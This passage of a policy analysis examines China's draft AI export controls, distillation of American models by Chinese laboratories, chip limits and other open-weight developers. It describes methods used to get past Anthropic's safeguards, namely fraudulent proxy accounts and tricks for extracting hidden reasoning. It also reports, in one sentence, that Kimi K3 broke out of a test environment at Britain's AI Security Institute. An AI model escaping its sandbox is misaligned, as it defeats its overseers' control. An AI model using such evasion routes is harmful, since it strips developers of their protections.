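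A company can avoid the size threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, as ChinaTalk points out. The ranking threshold would be harder to avoid. It covers any model in the global top ten for overall performance, specialized ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or other measures. A fairly weak model could therefore need a licence because it is popular. The draft does not specify whose rankings count.

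Press and legal accounts differ on the role of training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the restriction as covering models that were trained on important data and also either exceed two trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. The two law firms treat important data as a separate ground for requiring a licence. Their reading seems likely to be right because they go through the entries closely, and it would mean that a large model needs a licence whatever its training data.

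"Important data" is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions to the restriction on models trained on it. One applies if anyone can lawfully obtain the data from public sources. The other applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training set, the developer takes security measures, the model does not reproduce the data, and the data has not substantially improved research on core technologies in the field concerned. A model that qualified for either exception would still be subject to the thresholds for size, computation or ranking.

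### How open release would work under the draft

Two provisions ease the restrictions for open weights. The AI entries do not apply to technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. For new open-source releases of restricted technology, the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences, which let exports "proceed upon registration", according to the English version in the state newspaper Global Times.

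Under automatic licensing, a company wanting to publish a three-trillion-parameter model would file with the ministry, receive a licence without a full review, and put the weights online. The catalogue would no longer restrict the weights once they were public. Automatic licensing applies only to restricted technologies, so it would not cover a model trained on core data or a prohibited hacking tool.

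The ministry also says that a company needs no technology-export licence to sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, but it would need one to hand over the weights of an unpublished restricted model. Hosting is therefore slightly easier than publishing, and the difference would grow if the ministry became slow or selective in granting its automatic licences.

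The catalogue is still a draft, but a temporary registration rule took effect on 16 October. Until the final catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can require registration in other cases. Exporters must also describe any export made without a contract, and ChinaTalk thinks this requirement may be aimed partly at open-source releases. ChinaTalk also says that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with a registration rule, and that Beijing is gathering data to decide what to license.

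On 22 October, six days after the rule began, a state broadcaster's social media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an obvious interest in calming the industry, and its statement does not show whether any other company was delayed or refused.

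The consultation closed on 15 November, and Akin's summary of 20 November still describes the catalogue as a proposal. The ministries could change the thresholds or the treatment of open source before they adopt it. Until then, ChinaTalk notes, companies have a reason to publish large models early, because anything already public would be exempt.

### What the rules would mean for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 appears to be below the computation threshold, like every other released Chinese model, but its 2.8 trillion parameters put it well above the size threshold, which is enough to make it a restricted technology. It would also have met the ranking threshold in July, when it ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day of its release it became the first Chinese model to lead a widely watched coding leaderboard.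 Since the draft measures rank at the time of export, a company could lose its top-ten place while it waited for a licence, but a model this large would still be restricted because of its size.

However, Moonshot published the weights in July, so the draft would exempt them as already public. The exemption would not cover anything Moonshot kept private, such as its training code or intermediate versions of the model. The company would need a licence to sell those abroad.

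If Moonshot had waited until after the rules took effect, it could have sold access from its own servers in China without a licence, or published the weights under an automatic licence. Giving the weights privately to an American cloud company would probably have required an ordinary licence, since the announced shortcuts for moving weights abroad cover open-source releases and cloud servers that the Chinese company owns. So for the largest models, publishing the weights to the whole world would face lighter licensing requirements under the draft than selling them privately to one foreign customer.

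Two of the prohibitions could still have applied to Moonshot's model. Outsiders do not know whether Moonshot used any core data in training. It is unclear whether the ban on generating malicious code covers general-purpose models that are good at it, or only tools built for the purpose. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to look at a system's actual functions and technical measurements as well as its intended use. A cautious company might therefore want its next open model to be worse at hacking.

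### What companies did next

Some companies seem to have limited their models' cyber abilities before release. Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities and were better at defence. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest Qwen flagship without weights, so users could not download or customize the full version.

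Ding and Anderson present these changes as following the October proposal, which is plausible, but companies had other reasons too. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. In October, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organizations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon have cyber and biological abilities that could do real harm.

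Alibaba's decision is even harder to attribute to the draft. Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed for years without such a rule, and a company that thinks it has one of the best models in the world may want to charge for it. The draft promises automatic licences for open-source releases, so as written it would not have stopped Alibaba from publishing the weights.

For anyone worried about misuse, weaker hacking ability may matter more than the missing Qwen weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on offensive hacking from the training data is a cost-effective way to make open models less useful to attackers, though no method eliminates the risk. This probably lasts better than training a model to refuse, because a user can strip out refusals but would need the right data and more money to teach the model a skill it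 never learned. It is unclear from the public reports whether Tencent and Moonshot used this method or a more superficial one.

These changes make the open releases weaker, and Alibaba is not openly releasing its best model. But Chinese developers were still publishing weights in October, when DeepSeek and MiniMax both did so.

### Is Beijing closing the door?

Some observers think that Beijing has begun to treat its best models as assets to guard. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* drew that conclusion from the July talks. After the October draft, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described a potential shift in China's long embrace of open-weight models. Cheung and Wang had already predicted a system of tiers, in which companies could freely release basic models, the state would review frontier models, and the most sensitive models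 would stay in China. The draft is much like this, except that its middle tier gets an automatic licence instead of a security review.

Others think the government mainly wants to be able to stop a release if it needs to. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so now. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) had made a similar point about the July talks, saying that users should stop taking every future release for granted, even though Chinese open models were not about to disappear. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), puts more weight on bargaining, arguing that the United States controls chips and other upstream hardware and that China now has something of its own to withhold.

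The draft fits the second view better. A government that had decided to end open release would be unlikely to offer automatic licences for it, or to exempt anything companies publish before the rules take effect. The quick registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax also support this view. But the two views differ less than they seem to, because once companies have to file before every large release, the ministry can delay one, ask for changes or quietly advise against it without amending the catalogue. Outsiders might then think the company had chosen to keep its weights private.

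The ministry has also promised easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Anyone can download published weights, so the promise helps members only with technology that China does not publish. It suggests that officials can at least imagine offering some models only to friendly countries.

Whether developers release the weights of their next very large models will be better evidence of the restrictions' effect than the wording of the draft. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters. If it publishes their weights under an automatic licence, the restrictions will have changed little for open release. Alibaba might instead keep the weights private, either because of the ministry or for its own commercial reasons, and people outside China may not be able to tell which.

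### What an American monopoly could change

Beijing can stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, and a US monopoly would not change that. The monopoly could affect whether the company wants to publish and whether Beijing allows it, but some of these effects would make release more likely and others less likely.

A monopoly would probably increase demand for Chinese open models. The Manhattan Institute argues that developers choose them partly because American companies release open models too irregularly to plan around. A monopoly that kept its weights private would end American open releases at the frontier. Chinese companies would gain users and outside contributors by publishing, and Beijing would gain influence in countries that wanted a model they could run themselves. Z.ai's marketing of GLM-5.2 in June shows how quickly a company can exploit an American restriction.

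The monopoly might also make publishing less necessary for Chinese companies. If the American project sold little to foreigners, customers abroad would have fewer alternatives, and a Chinese company could charge more for access to a closed model. By Sharma's reasoning about incumbents, a company with none left to displace would also have less reason to give its work away. This effect would take longer to appear because Chinese companies would need enough chips to serve those customers. Washington has more influence over foreign developers through chips and distillation, which are separate from the decision to publish.

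Beijing might also copy the American policy. The Commerce Ministry defends its draft by citing other major economies' controls, and it chose a computation threshold that American officials used first. If Washington declared frontier models too dangerous for private companies to own, Chinese officials who wanted tighter control would have a precedent. But Beijing could just as easily conclude from it that its best models are strategic weapons and build its own closed national project. That would reduce the supply of open weights and worsen the race between the two countries.

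None of this would affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are already public. For later models, a monopoly would make the most difference if Beijing, for its own reasons, stopped Chinese developers from releasing weights. Even then, the difference would come mainly from the monopoly's ban on publication.

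## How far open models depend on American models and chips

A sealed American project might slow the development of Chinese open models, even though it couldn't stop anyone from publishing them. Chinese developers train their models partly on answers from American models, and they use American-designed chips for at least some of the training. The project could cut off the answers by not selling access to its models, while export controls already cover the chips. It is uncertain how much losing the answers would slow Chinese developers, but the evidence suggests that they would lose a useful shortcut and still be able to build strong models.

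### How distillation through a paid interface works

A laboratory that wants to distil an American model first needs access to it. Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so Chinese laboratories go through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts under false identities, spread requests across them, and replace any that Anthropic bans. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of other customers.

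The laboratory then writes prompts for the skill it wants its model to learn. A single request to act as an expert data analyst looks innocent, but Anthropic has seen variations on such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The laboratory stores each prompt with its answer. It also wants the reasoning the model writes before answering, because this shows a student model how to reach the answer.

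American companies now hide or summarize their models' reasoning, and the laboratories look for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one laboratory that asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Others saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

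Finally, the laboratory discards bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer more probable, one token at a time. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training reduces the sum of −log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), where *p* is the probability the student gives to the next token. Distillation in the original technical sense trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects newsletter post by one of the developers of the American open model Olmo 3, explains that paid interfaces don't reveal enough for that.

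A laboratory can also use an American model to score the answers its own model writes. The scores guide reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

### The allegations and the replies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (roughly, a prompt and its answer). It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, corroboration from other firms. It also said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting exchanges when it was detected, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic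 model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attributions largely on trust.

By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories, and most of its figures had risen. The figures cover different periods, so they are more useful for judging the scale of each campaign than for ranking the companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
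|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

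Some of the prompts in these exchanges came from outside the laboratories. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own and kept exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors.

OpenAI and the White House have made similar accusations. OpenAI warned lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models and those of other US laboratories, according to *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts in campaigns to copy American models.

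The boldest claim comes from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They don't measure how much ability the companies gained, and some of their dates are hard to reconcile. They say DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025 and long after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3.

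The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of that class, an attempt by Zhipu on Fable. None of this refutes the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported the February allegations. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the April memo by saying that China's progress came from its own dedication and international cooperation. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai treats the charge as a pretext for new technology controls.

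The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, points to Chinese research papers on how to distil the reasoning of frontier models and avoid detection. Many of the researchers work for institutions linked to the military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The papers are good evidence of intent, but they don't show how much the commercial laboratories gained.

### How much ability moves to the student

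There seems to be no independent estimate of how much weaker Chinese open models would be without American outputs. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic has since said, without giving figures, that distillation brought large gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns used.

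Experiments on smaller models show that one model can pass ability to another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models on benchmark questions, then trained students on what the teachers wrote for unrelated tasks. Every student improved on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, even those trained only on sequences of numbers. This makes it more plausible that, as Anthropic claims, a distilled model can gain skill in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly mention either.

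But the teachers had trained on benchmark data, and the Qwen and Gemma models in the experiment were not at the frontier. Some traits also transferred poorly. For example, students picked up a hidden tendency to refuse whenever a trigger appeared only weakly from the teacher's text, but much better when they could learn from its probabilities. Students that learn through a paid interface may therefore acquire a teacher's knowledge more readily than its other properties.

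The Interconnects post gives the most useful sense of scale for the February numbers. It considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a large model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, it assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in one of the fine-tuning datasets for Olmo 3. The Moonshot and MiniMax text could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

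The September counts are much larger. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times the number of exchanges that the post called negligible. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens at the same assumed length, although many may have been shorter.

Volume is a crude guide, however. Researchers have often found that training on a stronger model's outputs unexpectedly makes the student worse. Large-scale reinforcement learning also needs the student to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing, so a laboratory can use Claude to grade the attempts but not to produce them. Interconnects therefore doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' results. Kyle Chan said in written testimony for a House committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and cannot fully explain Chinese progress.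 Even Kratsios concedes in his memo that the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), yet Zhipu's open models score close to American ones. Distillation probably explains part of this, and more efficient methods explain another part. According to the Interconnects post, Chinese laboratories also approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look somewhat closer than they are. Distillation seems to help most with skills that a laboratory has not yet built its own training for, such as the use of software tools in 2026. If so, losing American outputs would delay laboratories in developing each new skill but would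 not stop them.

### What a sealed project would cut off

If the project sold no public access, foreign laboratories would stop getting new answers from the best American models. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use, and this is some evidence that restricting access prevents distillation.

The effect would take time to appear, because the laboratories would keep the transcripts they already have. They could also use existing open models as teachers. DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on data from R1. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot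 distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published.

Old transcripts and open teacher models would mostly help a laboratory match abilities that were already public. The laboratory would learn much less from them about what the project had discovered since it closed to outsiders. Still, a student model can overtake its teacher when its developer adds good data and further training. According to the Interconnects post, for example, Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus so well.

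Foreign developers would also still have research to draw on. In testimony to Congress, Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that DeepSeek had based its core approach directly on the work of American researchers. Papers already published would remain available, but a secretive project would presumably publish few new ones, so foreign developers would gradually lose that source as well. But they have many researchers of their own. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. People who leave American laboratories for jobs abroad also take ideas with them, which closing an interface does not prevent.

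If the project were closed to the public, programmers, hospitals and security teams who pay for the best American models would have to use older or foreign ones. The project could instead sell to a short list of approved customers, but their employees and software suppliers would then hold transcripts that someone might resell. SenseTime's vendors obtained transcripts from intermediaries, such as third-party applications, that had logged users' conversations with Claude. Each approved customer would make the project more useful but would also add a place from which transcripts could leak.

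### Chips

Chinese developers depend on American chips as well. Fist estimates that DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800s for roughly three months. The H800 is a version of the more powerful H100 with slower connections. Nvidia made it for the Chinese market to comply with the American export rules of the time. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never funding.

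Washington stopped sales of the H800 too in October 2023. It later partly loosened the controls, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for the H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, but not for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A licence doesn't guarantee a sale, because Beijing has pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

Chinese chips are so far only a partial substitute for American ones. DeepSeek can reportedly run its finished V4 model on them, but training a model is harder because thousands of chips must work together reliably for weeks. China therefore still has far less high-end computing power than the United States.

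The shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive. The American company's servers produce each answer, so a Chinese laboratory that buys answers is in effect using American chips. Getting round an account ban is also far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. Anthropic concludes that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, since a laboratory still needs advanced chips to distil at scale. The Interconnects post argues that a complete block on distillation is almost impossible and that restrictions on chip sales are far more effective.

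Chinese developers have also learned to do more with the chips they have. By Fist's figures, DeepSeek's V3 cost about a tenth as much to train as American models of similar ability from eight months earlier. He notes that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year across the industry, but at that rate it would fall only about two and a half times in eight months. DeepSeek's engineering probably explains much of the remaining saving. The agencies object that the published cost of $5.6 million leaves out the value of distilled data. If they are right, the saving was smaller than it looks.

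Two later methods concern attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the earlier ones. In ordinary attention, doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's sparse attention, introduced in 2025, uses a small scoring network to select the earlier tokens most likely to matter and runs the full calculation only on those. DeepSeek's design selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each token, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 205 million full comparisons instead of 5 billion. The scoring network still scores every pair, but each score takes much less computation than a full comparison.

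Moonshot's linear attention, from the same year, replaces most of the comparisons with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at each token, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The summary loses detail, so Moonshot's Kimi Linear design keeps one layer of ordinary attention for every three layers of linear attention.

Neither method requires answers from Claude or GPT, so Chinese laboratories could still use both if a sealed American project cut off access to those models. The methods save the most computing on long texts and less on the rest of training. Both companies published their designs, so American developers can use them too. The methods help Chinese laboratories manage with fewer chips, but they don't cancel out the American advantage.

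### What a monopoly would add to narrower controls

The United States already restricts chip exports without a monopoly. It can also punish distillation more directly. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would list the organizations responsible for distillation and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The September advisory recommends stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of accounts that run day and night at full capacity. Companies could also send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports.

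Private defences may already be working. On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had restricted the movement of Claude's reasoning between accounts, trained filters to spot attempts to extract it and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The safeguards also affected honest customers. Some developers had to change their software, and Anthropic now charges for certain requests that its filters block, even those blocked by mistake.

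The result rests on Anthropic's own evaluation, and the company admits it doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), whether a defence counts as broken also depends on how many queries the attacker can make, what data it already has and how much the interface reveals. If a 99% cut applied to every exchange in a campaign as large as Alibaba's, 1.5 million would still get through. A 90% cut would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three companies in the February accusation collected in total.

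A monopoly could go further than these defences by refusing to sell at all, which is easier for a state project than for a company that depends on sales. Anthropic says fighting distillation has already meant turning away significant revenue, according to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A monopoly could also apply the same safeguards to every American frontier model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable. It gave up because of the safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff considered less protected. A legal standard could also require the same safeguards at all companies, and would work if regulators enforced it well.

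According to Anthropic, a US government centre then assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks, although Zhipu had failed with its first choice of teacher model. If the project sealed only the newest American models, a laboratory in Zhipu's position could still use the next-best ones. To prevent that, the project would have to take older models off the market, including many that the public uses every day.

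## Who else could train and publish a strong model

Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open-weight models, but three American companies and one French company also released weights for models with 500 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters between July and December 2026. A monopoly could take over or forbid the American efforts, but not the French one. If training methods keep improving, many more organizations will be able to afford to train models as capable as today's best within a few years.

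### American developers

Amazon released the largest of these models, Ergo, on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026) reports that developers can download it, modify it and build it into commercial products under a free licence, subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy. According to CNA's *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference*, Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chips division, said that no American company with Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model and that Amazon had decided to fill the gap. Amazon rents out servers and designs its own chips, so it can profit when people run a free model on them.

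Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published its first model in July. According to the company's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. The company sells a service for customizing models, so it too can make money from weights it gives away. It followed in November with Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion parameters. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said the weights would stay private for about a week while outsiders finished testing the model's safety. The forecasting company FutureSearch says Thinking Machines Lab has since released them.

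Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, has raised about $4.6 billion and published the weights of its first model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October, according to FutureSearch. Beam has 501 billion parameters. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company has agreed to pay $150 million a month until the end of 2029 for chips in a SpaceX data centre. The payments would total $6.3 billion, more than Reflection has raised, though either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. A national project that took over the data centre could therefore stop Reflection's training by cancelling the lease.

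These models are well behind the leading Chinese models. On the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46.5, Inkling 2 Small about 31 and Beam about 18. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) said publishing the weights would make Inkling 2 Small the highest-scoring open model from outside China. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11% chance of having the top open-weight model at any point before 2028.

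Nvidia has been a steadier publisher. In December 2025 it announced the Nemotron 3 models in three sizes, along with training data and practice environments for reinforcement learning (Nvidia, 2025). The largest was the best American open model until July, when Inkling overtook it by 41 points to 38 on an older version of the index. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Nvidia released more open models in October, and UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* reports that it plans to expand the range again.

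OpenAI and Meta publish less regularly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, was its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. By July 2026 it was 17 points behind Inkling, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*. Meta had gone quiet after Llama 4 by November 2025, when The ATOM Project listed American developers, but it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

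The closed laboratories could publish stronger models than any of these, because they already have them. They don't release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute. The institute proposes letting laboratories cooperate on security under an antitrust exemption if they regularly publish capable models after independent risk tests. A monopoly would instead make such releases less likely.

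The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, works on a smaller scale. It publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models as well as the weights. The largest Olmo 3 model, from late 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Ai2 received $152 million from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, and the first computers paid for by the award came online in May, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). In October it released Olmo-core 3, free software for training large mixture-of-experts models.

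The US government is therefore paying for open models. Kratsios, of the White House, said in the NSF announcement that the administration wanted America to produce the leading open-source and open-weight models. In August the White House also exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews, according to FutureSearch. To create a monopoly, the government would have to reverse this policy or design the monopoly to allow open models.

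### Developers abroad

The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which roughly 50 billion are active. Anyone may download and retrain it, but companies that want to sell access to it need a separate licence, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral says the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. In September the company raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung.

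Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. Each does roughly the work of two or more of the older H100s, so Mistral's cluster is close to The ATOM Project's minimum of 10,000 H100s. A company can afford a cluster of this size with one large funding round.

Switzerland's Apertus is a public project of two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. It comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, the Swiss AI Initiative describes the model's data, code and methods as fully public. Version 1.5 came out in July. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September, but that weaknesses on important tasks still limited its competitiveness.

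The Swiss team is now training Apertus 2.0 on thousands of GPUs and expects to release it in 2027. Imanol Schlag, who helps lead the project, justifies the work by saying Switzerland cannot count on access to foreign AI. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* gives the June shutdown of Anthropic's models as the best-known example of this risk. An American monopoly that sold little abroad would give other governments the same reason to fund their own models.

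The table shows how a monopoly would probably treat each developer if the ban began at 10^26 FLOP.

| Developer | Recent open-weight model | Main funding | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | Investors and sales | Absorb |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | Its other businesses | Absorb |
| Amazon | Ergo | Its other businesses | Absorb the model team, or keep Amazon as a supplier of data centres |
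| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 | Chip sales | Keep as a supplier; forbid frontier-sized models |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | $2 billion round in 2025 | Forbid only larger successors |
| Reflection | Beam 1.0 | About $4.6 billion raised | Forbid only larger successors, but perhaps take its rented chips |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3 | Philanthropy, NSF and Nvidia | Leave alone |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | €3 billion round in 2026 | Outside American law, but dependent on Nvidia chips |
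| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public institutions | Outside American law |

### Where a compute threshold would draw the line

A ban on frontier training needs a test that a developer can apply before it starts. Total computation is convenient because the developer can estimate it from the training plan, at six operations per active parameter for each training token. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder, and by this estimate the first stage of training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would allow Inkling and a successor trained with nine times as much computation.

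The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An American ban at that threshold would have covered Inkling but not Trinity Large, an open model with 13 billion active parameters from the American start-up Arcee. Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Olmo 3 took slightly less.

Developers can also avoid most of the computation by starting from someone else's weights. In a technical report, the information company Thomson Reuters argues that a wide range of institutions can reach frontier performance by further training existing open models. This claim deserves some caution because a company can match the frontier in its own specialty without matching it in general. But some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute.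 A threshold that counted only the new computation would not cover those models, while one that also counted the original training would require a hospital to get the government's permission to fine-tune a very large model.

Computation also does not track ability very closely. Inkling 2 Small has less than half as many active parameters as Inkling, but the company says it scores far higher. However, it generates about four times as many tokens per task as the earlier Inkling Small, so part of the improvement comes from using more computation when users run it.

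### Why the line moves

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, so it falls almost threefold a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months means a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Fist's figure for the fall in cost, fourfold a year, is within that range.

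Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to produce today. If efficiency improved threefold a year, then after three years it would take 10^26 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, slightly faster than the top of Epoch AI's range, it would take 10^26 ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The last column of the table converts these figures into time on a cluster the size of Mistral's, assuming each of the 3,800 GPUs completes 10^15 useful operations a second. That is a reasonable guess for chips of that generation, and it means the cluster would need about ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

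| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time on the cluster after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 52 days |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 11 days |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 5 days |
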